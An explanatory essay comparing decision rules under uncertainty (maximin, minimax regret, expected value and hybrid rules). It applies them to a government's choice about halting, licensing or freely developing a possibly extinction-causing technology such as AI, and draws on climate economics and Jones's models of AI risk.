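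Most people would probably put extinction well past that point, which would make minimax regret as strict as maximin, requiring a halt even if the safety conditions were very unlikely to fail. But the threshold rises with the benefit, so if Open development yielded 1,000 in the safe state, L would have to exceed 920. Someone who cares about the very long term may assign enormous numbers to both outcomes, and the recommendation would then depend on which number is larger.

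The rule has another awkward property when there are only two options and two states. Suppose option a is better in state 1 and option b is better in state 2. Then a has the smaller largest regret if

u(b, 2) − u(a, 2) < u(a, 1) − u(b, 1).

Moving the terms around gives

u(a, 1) + u(a, 2) > u(b, 1) + u(b, 2).

This is the condition for option *a* to have the higher expected value when each state has a probability of 50%. A government choosing between Halt and Open development might adopt minimax regret because it can't say how likely the danger is. It would then make the same choice as a government that put the probability of extinction under Open development at 50%.

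Minimax regret gives the same answer as maximizing expected value at equal odds in the simplest choice between stopping and going ahead, but generally not when there are more states or options. In the table above, if L is 0 and the three states are equally likely, Halt has the highest expected value, at 40, compared with about 37 for Licensing and 33 for Open development, yet minimax regret ranks Halt last.

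### Options that nobody chooses

The main objection to minimax regret is that an option can affect the choice without being chosen. With the original payoffs, if Licensing is impractical, only Halt and Open development remain. The rule then selects Open development, because its largest regret is 40, compared with 60 for Halt.

Then someone proposes an emergency defence programme that would work extremely well if the technology is dangerous but would be ruinously wasteful if it is safe.

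| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Largest regret before the proposal | Largest regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Open development | 100 | 0 | 40 | 95 |
| Defence programme | 0 | 95 | none | 100 |

The best available payoff in the dangerous state has risen from 40 to 95, so Open development now has a regret of 95 there. The rule switches to Halt and rejects the programme, even though the payoffs of Halt and Open development haven't changed. A less wasteful programme would give the same result as long as its payoff in the safe state was below 40. If Licensing becomes practical again, the rule still selects Halt, because Licensing's largest regret is now 65.

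This could be a serious weakness in politics. An official who wanted a halt could get one by proposing a defence programme that everyone expected to be rejected. Officials could also argue at length about whether the programme was feasible, even though none of them intended to adopt it.

Other rules have flaws too. In "Games Against Nature" (1954), Milnor listed conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy and proved that no rule satisfies them all. One condition is that adding an option should not change the ranking of the existing ones. Minimax regret fails this condition, while maximin and the rule of choosing the highest average payoff, with every state equally likely, both meet it.

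Maximin violates a different condition, which is that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change the ranking. Suppose a natural disaster that no policy can affect would occur only in the safe state and lower every payoff there by 30. Halt's lowest payoff falls from 40 to 10, while Licensing's stays at 30, so maximin now favors Licensing instead of Halt. Yet the disaster seems irrelevant to the choice, since it does the same damage under every policy. It doesn't change the minimax regret ranking, because the gaps between the payoffs remain the same.

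The equal-odds rule fails because listing a state twice can change which option it favors. With two states, safe and dangerous, Open development averages 50 and Halt averages 40, so the rule favors Open development. If an analyst splits the dangerous state into accidents and misuse, with the same payoffs in each, Open development's average falls to about 33 and the rule favors Halt. Maximin and minimax regret each give the same answer with or without the split.

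Defenders of minimax regret can therefore say that every decision rule gives up something, and that a new option can change how their rule ranks the existing ones only if it beats them all in some state. With the defence programme available, people could do very well in the dangerous state, so it's reasonable to say that Open development would waste a larger opportunity than it would without the programme. Manski's general attitude to axioms suggests a further reply, since he judges a rule by the results of using it and gives less weight to whether its choices fit an appealing pattern across hypothetical cases.

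These replies work best when people agree on what is feasible. DeCanio and colleagues measure each climate policy against the best emissions path their model allows. Adding another path the model allows to the shortlist can't change that standard, because the comparison already includes it. Governments have no complete list of policies for a new technology, so they would at least need to check whether including or excluding a disputed option changes the recommendation.

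### Dividing the population

As with treatments A and B, minimax regret often recommends dividing a population between policies. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates this with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. Only one of the two available treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal.

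If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole community will either live or die. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half will certainly survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. Minimax regret favours the even split, because the agency can then fall short of the best result by at most half the population. Someone mainly concerned with preventing extinction would also favour it, since some people survive whichever treatment works.

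Suppose that 60% of the world adopts Open development, 40% adopts Halt, and the total payoff is the weighted average of the two. If the technology is safe, the payoff is 76, which is 24 less than the best policy would give. If it is dangerous, the payoff is 16, again 24 less than the best. The largest regret is 24, compared with 40 for Open development everywhere and 60 for Halt everywhere. No other split between the two has a smaller largest regret, though Licensing does, at 20.

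Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity*, finds that the minimax-regret rule divides people between treatments in a large class of nonlinear problems, not just linear ones. In the simple case, linearity matters less than the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome.

That assumption fails if a single developer can cause human extinction. The 40% who adopted Halt would die with the rest, so the payoff in the dangerous state would be 0, not 16. In the safe state, the world would get 76, compared with 100 if everyone had adopted Open development. Open development everywhere therefore dominates the split, which gives up some of the benefits without protecting anyone.

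Learning by experiment is also harder when a failure could cause human extinction. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) suggested that some American states might try to suppress the virus while others only slowed its spread. The federal government could then encourage the policies that worked better as evidence came in. He quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". That was only partly true of COVID-19, because infected people travel. With a technology that could cause extinction, one state's failed experiment might leave no one elsewhere to apply the lesson.

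Some of a technology's harms stay local, and governments can diversify against those. For example, school districts can try different rules for AI tutors and compare the results. But these trials provide little evidence about whether a more powerful system could kill everyone.

### A trial on climate policy

Climate economists have applied minimax regret in detail. They have several credible climate models that give different forecasts, and no agreed way to weight them. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) proposed the rule in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* as a way to choose a policy without weighting the models. Their 2022 study added uncertainty about the discount rate, which determines how much less a cost counts the later it occurs.

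Economists disagree about the discount rate partly for moral reasons. William Nordhaus discounted the welfare of future generations by 3% a year, while Nicholas Stern used only 0.1%. Largely for this reason, Stern wanted rapid cuts in emissions and Nordhaus preferred slower, more modest ones. DeCanio and colleagues treated the discount rate as part of the state of the world, just like the facts about the climate.

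They used six climate models and reduced each to a single number for how much the world warms per tonne of carbon. The most sensitive model gives about 55% more warming than the least sensitive. They combined the models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, to produce 42 possible states. For each state they calculated the path of emission cuts that would minimise the total cost of the cuts and climate damage. Their options were those 42 paths and a policy of making no cuts.

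With their central estimates of costs and damages, minimax regret picked the path designed for a 2% discount rate and the second most sensitive model. These are the largest regrets of that policy and three others, as a percentage of the discounted value of world GDP:

| Policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| Designed for a 2% rate and the second most sensitive model | 0.273 |
| Designed for a 1% rate and the most sensitive model | 0.526 |
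| Designed for a 7% rate and the least sensitive model | 13.467 |
| No cuts in emissions | 44.201 |

In this model, preparing for a worse problem than the real one costs little, but underpreparing can be very expensive. DeCanio and colleagues repeated the calculation with nine combinations of assumptions about costs and damages. Each time, the rule led to a policy designed for a 2% discount rate. Warming peaked below 2 °C in seven of the nine, even if the most sensitive model was correct.

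The low discount rates strongly influence this result. Under one of the middle models, making no cuts costs 0.79% of discounted GDP at a 5% rate, compared with 0.51% for the best policy. At a 1% rate, the figures are 42.02% and 3.51%. The largest possible regrets therefore come from the states in which the future counts most. Someone who rejects a 1% rate on moral grounds might object that the rule gives other people's values too much influence. Calling the result a compromise also assumes that losing 1% of discounted GDP is equally serious at every rate.

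The model is deliberately simple. The planner chooses a path at the start and can't revise it as evidence arrives. Manski acknowledges that the study omitted uncertainty about what emissions would be without a climate policy and did not fully explore uncertainty about damages and the cost of cuts. It also left out how gains and losses are distributed among people. Human extinction is not one of the outcomes, and including it would mean giving it a value on the same scale as lost GDP. The recommendation could then depend on that value, as it does on L in the example.

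### Robust decision making

It can be hard to find the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, even in a problem simpler than most policy problems. Guggenberger and Huang consider a policymaker who chooses between two treatments after testing each on 300 people. Even after they use symmetry to shorten the list, more than 10^13,000 possible rules remain for turning the results into a choice. Their algorithm took 51 minutes on a desktop computer to find one that was practically as good as the best.

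Robust decision making uses regret more loosely. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts first run a computer model under many sets of assumptions, each representing a possible future. They calculate the regret of every candidate strategy in every future and look for one whose regret is fairly small in most of them. They then look for the conditions in which that strategy does badly and try to improve it, often by adding a plan to change course if certain warning signs appear. They repeat the process with the revised strategy.

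This differs from minimax regret because the largest regret doesn't automatically determine the choice. The analysts show decision-makers where a strategy fails and let them judge whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about. In related work, *Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges* compares nine climate policy regimes by whether they stabilise carbon dioxide emissions and keep warming below 2 °C, rather than by regret.

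The RAND method lets analysts keep redesigning the candidate policies instead of picking one from a fixed list. It suits problems in which a government can notice that a strategy is failing and correct it, but extinction would leave no chance to do so. A strategy could have small regret in 990 of 1,000 modelled futures and end in extinction in the other 10, and it might look robust if the analysts only counted successes. Those figures would not mean that the risk of extinction was 1%, because the number of futures of each kind depends on which assumptions the analysts decided to try.

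## The case for weighing outcomes by their probability

In robust decision making, officials wait until the end to judge how plausible a danger is. Supporters of expected value want officials to make that judgement at the start and express it as a probability. They object to maximin and minimax regret mainly because neither rule uses such probabilities. In the original example, maximin leads to Halt and minimax regret leads to Licensing, whether the technology has a 90% chance of being dangerous or one chance in a billion.

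Unlike Harsanyi's traveller, a government considering a new technology has no safety record to consult, but it does have other evidence. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that statistical models, trends in technology and near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis all bear on the risk of a global catastrophe, even though none has yet occurred. Such evidence might lower an estimate of the risk from 50% to 1%, but a worst-case rule would still give the same advice because the danger has not been ruled out.

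### Savage's theorem

The best-known argument for expected value comes from Savage, who also proposed minimax regret. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, without assuming any probabilities, he stated seven axioms that he thought a reasonable person's preferences among options would satisfy. He then proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if she had given each state of the world a probability and each outcome a value, and always picked the option with the highest expected value.

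The first axiom requires her to rank all the options she can imagine. Given any two, she must prefer one or be indifferent, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. The second is the sure-thing principle, which has caused most of the controversy. Two more keep her tastes separate from her beliefs. Her ranking of outcomes can't depend on the state in which they occur, and her view of which event is the better bet can't depend on the size of the prize. The other three are mostly technical. One assumes that she can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any single piece would not reverse a strict preference.

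Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the decision. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concluded that he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. As an axiom, the principle is that if two options have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect which of them a person prefers. Expected value satisfies it because an expected value is a sum with one term for each state, and equal terms cancel when two options are compared.

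Maximin violates the principle. Suppose there were a third state, an unrelated war, in which all three policies had the same payoff. Maximin would rank Halt above Licensing if that payoff were 60, but would rank them equally if it were 20, because 20 would then be the lowest payoff of each. Minimax regret violates the first axiom, because its ranking of Halt and Open development changed when someone proposed the defence programme.

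Critics think the sure-thing principle is unreasonable when probabilities are unknown. Their standard example is one the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black, because they know how many balls are red. But if yellow also wins on either bet, most people switch to black, because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. The sure-thing principle forbids the switch, since a yellow ball gives the same result whichever bet they choose. No single probability of drawing black can explain both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

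Savage's followers regard the switch as a mistake that people should correct when they notice it. Ellsberg replied that some people who fully understood the principle reconsidered their choices and kept them. If preferring known odds to unknown ones is reasonable, a government could reasonably favour a halt because its results are easier to foresee, and an expected-value calculation would not capture that reason.

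Other critics reject the first axiom. An official may be unable to say whether a licensing scheme or a pause would be better, yet not think them equally good, and making one slightly cheaper might not settle the matter. Savage himself thought his theory applied only in what he called small worlds, where people can foresee everything that matters to the decision. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone's probabilities are accurate. Someone convinced that AI is harmless and someone convinced that it will kill everyone can both satisfy all seven axioms. A government that accepts the axioms has a reason to act on some probability, but the axioms don't help it find the right one.

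### Break-even probabilities

Often the government doesn't need a precise figure. Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous. The expected values of the three policies are then

Halt: 40

Licensing: 80(1 − p) + 30p = 80 − 50p

Open development: 100(1 − p) + 0p = 100 − 100p.

A break-even probability is one at which two options have the same expected value. It is 0.4 for Open development and Licensing, and 0.8 for Licensing and Halt. Open development is therefore best when p is below 0.4, Licensing between 0.4 and 0.8, and Halt above 0.8. Two officials who put the danger at 45% and 75% would both choose Licensing, despite their large disagreement.

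These thresholds look reckless, because a government that expected Open development to cause extinction with 35% probability would still choose it. The problem is the payoffs, which must reflect the gambles people would accept for expected value to make sense. Scoring extinction at 0, Halt at 40 and the full benefit at 100 implies that people would accept up to a 60% risk of extinction to get the full benefit instead of a halt, which hardly anyone would.

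Suppose we lower extinction's score to −L, as before. Open development now beats Licensing only if

p < 20 / (50 + L).

The 20 is what Licensing gives up if the technology is safe. The denominator adds that 20 to the 30 + L that Licensing saves if the technology is dangerous. When L is 950, the threshold is 2%, and when L is 9,950, it is 0.2%. If L is large enough, expected value rules out Open development almost as strictly as maximin does. As L grows, the expected-value ranking of policies depends increasingly on their chance of extinction, which brings it close to maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

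Expected value still favors Licensing in more cases than maximin does. If the safety conditions are certain to prevent extinction, Halt is better only when p is above 80%, however large L is. If they would instead fail in one dangerous case out of ten, and L is 950, Halt is the best policy when p is above about 27%. If they would fail in one case out of a hundred, the threshold is about 67%. Both worst-case rules would still pick Halt, however unlikely the failure.

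### How much risk greater wealth could justify

An L of 950 is arbitrary, but economists can estimate something similar from how people trade money against the risk of death. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that made everyone much richer. His answer depends largely on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

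Jones represents this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, so welfare can rise without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. He also sets the value of a year of life for a typical American at about $250,000, or six times the person's annual consumption, based on the usual estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

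In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Because 10% is ten times 1%, another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. A year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so eventually they should stop using AI.

If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, the value of life rises faster and they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, for either value of γ, because the gain is then only five times the risk and a year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption.

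Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting for three kinds of benefit:

| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Consumption grows 10% a year and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
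| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because welfare has a ceiling and people in the fast-growing economy are already approaching it. Economists commonly use values of γ above 1, which favours the cautious rows. If Halt stands for Jones's world without AI and the 100 for his world with 10% growth, a limit of 4.9% corresponds to an L of about 1,100. Open development would then beat Licensing only if the probability of danger were below 1.7%.

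Longer lives would justify far more extinction risk than greater wealth would. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years don't lose value as fast as extra consumption does. Bostrom also weighs longer lives against the risk of extinction in his 2026 model of when to develop superintelligence.

In Jones's model, people who care more about future generations accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI brings infinite consumption and also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because everyone in later generations would live longer too. That result depends on adding up welfare across people and years, and many would take it as an argument against doing so. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many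 people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. His calculations leave out the possibility of waiting until researchers have made AI safer.

### What safety is worth to people alive today

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it less dangerous. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response.

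The right amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Because nobody knows the true figures, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He varied the risk from 0% to 2% and the removable share of it from 0% to 100%, along with how well the spending worked, how much people valued their lives and how soon the danger would arrive. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65.1% of the simulations, and the average best amount was 8.1%. In 33.1%, it was best to spend nothing, typically because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. For example, the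 best amount would be zero if the central case had a risk of 0.1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective.

When Jones also counted future people, equal in number to those alive now, the share of simulations in which spending at least 1% was justified rose to 84.2%. The simulations are evidence that the case for spending holds under a wide range of assumptions. But the percentages are not probabilities that the spending would be worthwhile, because Jones chose the ranges himself and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk of extinction.

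Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate its value to the United States as follows:

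- With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting that sum by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans alive today, so their share is worth about $517 billion.

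The package is therefore worth funding even for a government that cares only about its present citizens. Most of the assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

The weakest step in the argument is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. It is an informed guess that, across a vast number of imagined worlds that fit our present evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. In the cautious version of the calculation, the package would have to lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to pay for itself, so the guess doesn't have much room for error. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

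Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out distant generations. They think a government that regarded the loss of all future people as an overwhelming moral loss would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would not accept that.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

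The main difficulty with expected value is that an imagined disaster with almost no evidence behind it can outweigh every ordinary consideration if it is large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Someone who counts trillions of future lives might set L at 2 trillion, and would then have to reject Open development if there were more than one chance in 100 billion that it was dangerous. The decision would depend on the difference between a probability of one in 100 billion and one in 100 trillion, which nobody can tell apart.

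If the loss is infinite, expected value gives the government no guidance. Every policy, including a halt, carries some chance of extinction from some cause, and so would have an expected value of minus infinity. The philosopher Alan Hájek raised a related objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite bliss is reason enough to try to believe in God. He argued that almost anything a person does has some chance of leading them to believe, and so also has infinite expected value.

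Switching from expected value to a worst-case rule does not avoid the problem of one improbable state deciding the choice, because that can happen under both. Expected value at least gives such a state little weight unless the loss would be enormous.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Tiny probabilities can dominate a calculation even without a far-fetched story. The economist Weitzman (2009) derived what he called the dismal theorem from fairly ordinary statistics in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

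If the growth of consumption between now and the distant future follows a bell curve of known width, extreme collapses are so rare that they hardly affect the average. But economists have to estimate the width from limited data, very little of which comes from disasters. Allowing for the chance that the curve is wider than estimated makes extreme collapses more probable, which gives the distribution fat tails.

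The probability of a collapse of size x now falls roughly in proportion to 1/xᵐ, where m is larger when there are more data. The value of an extra unit of consumption to the people living through the collapse rises in proportion to e^(γx), where γ measures how fast consumption loses value, as in Jones's models. An exponential eventually outgrows any power of x, so the product of the two rises without limit, no matter how many data the economists collect. People today should therefore be willing to give up an unlimited amount to guarantee their descendants one more unit of consumption.

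Weitzman knew that no society would give up an unlimited amount of present consumption for a little more in the future. He therefore set a minimum level of consumption in his model and tied it to the value that a society places on its own survival. He proved that the amount worth giving up grows without limit as that value does.

In his example, a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5% and γ is 2. If survival is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If it is worth 100 times annual consumption, which is closer to the usual estimates for a single life, they should be willing to give up about 33%. Nobody knows which multiple is right for a whole civilisation.

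Weitzman, writing about climate change, roughly estimated a 1% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 20 °C. He listed "runaway computer systems", pandemics and asteroids among half a dozen other dangers that might be as bad in the worst case, but he thought none was nearly as critical.

William Nordhaus, who had used his own climate models to recommend a more gradual policy, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions (Nordhaus 2009, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*). *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) examines those conditions more closely. The first is that losses must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption. A society that treated this loss as unlimited would pay even if the probability of a collision were a decimal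 point followed by a million zeros and a one. Nordhaus thought that real societies accept such tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous, and that the loss must therefore be finite.

The second condition is that the tails must be very fat, or people must be extremely averse to risk. Ordinary fat tails aren't enough. Nordhaus explains the difference with a building code that sets how far houses must stand from an earthquake fault. Officials might require 100 metres based on earthquakes that have a 1% chance of occurring in a year, then repeat the calculation for earthquakes ten times rarer and a hundred times rarer. If the required distance levels off, rare earthquakes may matter a great deal, but officials can still find the best policy. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep growing and there would be no best policy. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case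 like that, even in climate change.

He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, the losses from them would be the same under every policy and would drop out of the comparison, much as the sure-thing principle requires.

Weitzman answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that people would not pay an infinite amount, and that an economist can easily remove the infinity by limiting the losses or cutting off the tail. But the result is a large finite number that depends on where the economist sets the limit or cutoff, and there may be little evidence for choosing one place over another.

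Both men have a point about extinction. If the loss of everyone alive is finite, L is finite and the expected values exist, as Nordhaus would say. But when L is large, multiplying it by ten cuts the threshold for Open development to about a tenth, which is the kind of sensitivity that worried Weitzman.

### Capping values and ignoring small probabilities

One remedy is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. Jones's ceiling on welfare does this for benefits, which is why infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% when γ is 2. The mathematician Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's seven axioms together require both an upper and a lower bound on the values a person assigns to outcomes.

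A limit on losses is harder to accept. A very high limit still lets tiny probabilities dominate the calculation. A limit low enough to prevent this makes all disasters close to it count as about equally bad. A person might then have to treat the death of everyone alive as nearly as bad as that loss plus the loss of every later generation. Some people do think so, but others would be adopting a moral view they reject in order to fix the calculation.

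The other remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, as zero. People do something like this when they ignore the risk of being hit by a meteorite. Weitzman objected that such cut-offs are arbitrary, and that uncertainty about a small probability is a poor reason to set it to exactly zero.

Whether a risk passes a threshold also depends on how people divide it up. Suppose laboratories plan 10,000 experiments, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Every experiment passes a threshold of one in a million, but together they have about a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator could apply the threshold to the total instead, but would then have to decide which experiments to count together.

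Expected value may justify precautions against AI without either remedy. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and his own central case assumes only 1%. Probabilities that large would pass any sensible threshold, and his argument for spending counts only people who are already alive. The charge of fanaticism is much stronger against someone who defends a measure with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success by pointing to the number of people who might live in the distant future. With AI, the more serious problem for expected value is that people who have studied the danger disagree widely about its probability.

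## Rules that give the worst case extra weight

Expected value is hard to apply when people disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, but maximin ignores whatever they know about that probability. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that fall between the two.

### Mixing the best case and the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested looking at each option's best payoff as well as its worst. The chooser picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express how pessimistic he is, and gives each option the score

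α × (lowest payoff) + (1 − α) × (highest payoff).

The rule is the same as maximin when α is 1, and only the best case counts when α is 0. In the original example, Halt scores 40, Licensing scores 80 − 50α and Open development scores 100 − 100α. Open development therefore scores highest when α is below 0.4, Licensing when α is between 0.4 and 0.8, and Halt when α is above 0.8.

Those are also the break-even probabilities under expected value, because Licensing and Open development both do worst in the dangerous state and best in the safe one. But α measures how optimistic or pessimistic the chooser is, not how likely the dangerous state is. If researchers found that the technology was a thousand times less likely to be dangerous than they had thought, an official following Hurwicz's rule would have no reason to change policy.

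Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything between the best case and the worst. Suppose the safety conditions under Licensing fail once in a million dangerous cases. Licensing and Open development then have the same worst case, extinction, but Open development has the better best case. The rule therefore ranks Open development above Licensing for every α below 1, even though Licensing would almost always prevent the disaster.

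### The worst average over a range of probabilities

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 for people who can narrow a probability down to a range but not to a single figure. They would calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range, take the lowest, and choose the option for which that lowest value is highest. In symbols, the rule picks the option that solves

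maxₐ minₚ EV(a, p),

where EV(a, p) is the expected value of option a when the probability of danger is p. Economists call this maxmin expected utility. The philosopher Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, points out that it becomes ordinary expected value when the range shrinks to one figure, and maximin when the chooser can't exclude any probability.

The rule fits the choices that most people make about Ellsberg's urn. The urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, so in the worst case a bet on black has no chance of winning, while a bet on red always has a one-in-three chance. If yellow also wins, a bet on black has a two-in-three chance whatever the urn holds, while a bet on red might have only a one-in-three chance. Someone who follows the rule therefore bets on red in the first case and black in the second.

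For the three policies, the answer depends on the range.

| Option | Lowest average if danger is 5% to 50% likely | Lowest average if danger is 10% to 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 40 |
| Licensing | 55 | 65 |
| Open development | 50 | 70 |

The rule picks Licensing for the first range and Open development for the second. In this example only the top of the range matters, so a range of 49% to 50% would give the same result as 5% to 50%. Anyone who persuaded the government that a 90% danger was credible would get a halt, even if every other adviser put the danger near 5%.

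In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson calls the rule arguably too cautious and mentions a softer version. It applies Hurwicz's mixture to each option's lowest and highest averages. If both averages get equal weight and the range is 5% to 50%, Open development scores 72.5 and Licensing about 66, so Open development wins instead. Licensing wins only if the lowest average gets more than about 78% of the weight.

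### Discounting the chance of doing better

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a formula for risk-avoidance, the practice of giving worse scenarios extra weight. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from an option's worst payoff and adds the possible improvement, discounted for the risk of not getting it. If an option pays b with probability q and a smaller amount w otherwise, its score is

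w + r(q)(b − w).

The function r rises from 0 to 1 as q does. If r(q) = q, the score is the expected value. For a cautious person, r(q) is smaller than q. For example, if r(q) = q², a 90% chance of the better result counts as 81%. When an option has more than two possible payoffs, the score includes each further improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

Buchak's rule can explain a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This combination violates the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both sides. Buchak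 thinks the combination can be rational, since a person may reasonably value a guarantee.

If r(q) = q², Open development is best when the probability of danger is below about 23%, Licensing is best from there to about 55%, and Halt is best above that. Under expected value, the thresholds are 40% and 80%. If extinction scores −950 and Licensing reliably prevents it, the limit for Open development is about 1%, compared with 2% under expected value. This version of the rule gives a small risk of extinction about twice the weight that expected value gives it, whereas maximin would not allow the risk at all.

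The rule does not specify the shape of r, and a government choosing for millions of people would have to decide whose level of caution to use. More caution also does not always mean more effort to prevent extinction, since the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that a sufficiently risk-averse person might prefer extinction to a future that could go terribly wrong.

### A guaranteed minimum

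Another compromise is to set a floor, discard every option whose worst payoff is below it, and choose the remaining option with the highest expected value. With a floor of 30, Open development is discarded, and Licensing has the highest expected value unless danger is more than 80% likely. With a floor of 35, only Halt is left. With a floor of 50, no option is left to choose.

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) describes the experiments that Sunstein cites in support of such a compromise. The 98 experiments, with students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, tested which principle of income distribution people would agree on if they didn't know their own place in the distribution. Rawls had predicted that people would choose maximin, and Harsanyi that they would choose the highest average income.

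The students worked in groups of five. They read about four principles: maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average income, maximizing the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and maximizing the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. They had to pass a test on the principles' meaning. In most versions of the experiment, each student then applied a principle to four practice tables of incomes, drew a slip that assigned them to an income class, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income.

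The group then had to agree on one principle, usually unanimously and by secret ballot, after a discussion averaging about 25 minutes. It could also propose its own principles. The experimenters used the chosen principle to select a distribution that the students had not seen, and again assigned the incomes by lot. If a group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. In some versions the students had to earn their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes, without knowing in advance what the task would be.

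Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the highest average income with a floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, and one chose maximin. The North American groups typically set the floor between $10,000 and $11,500 a year, slightly above the poverty line that the experimenters had in mind, while the Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000. In the discussions, students worried that people would starve without a floor and that nobody would work hard if it were too high.

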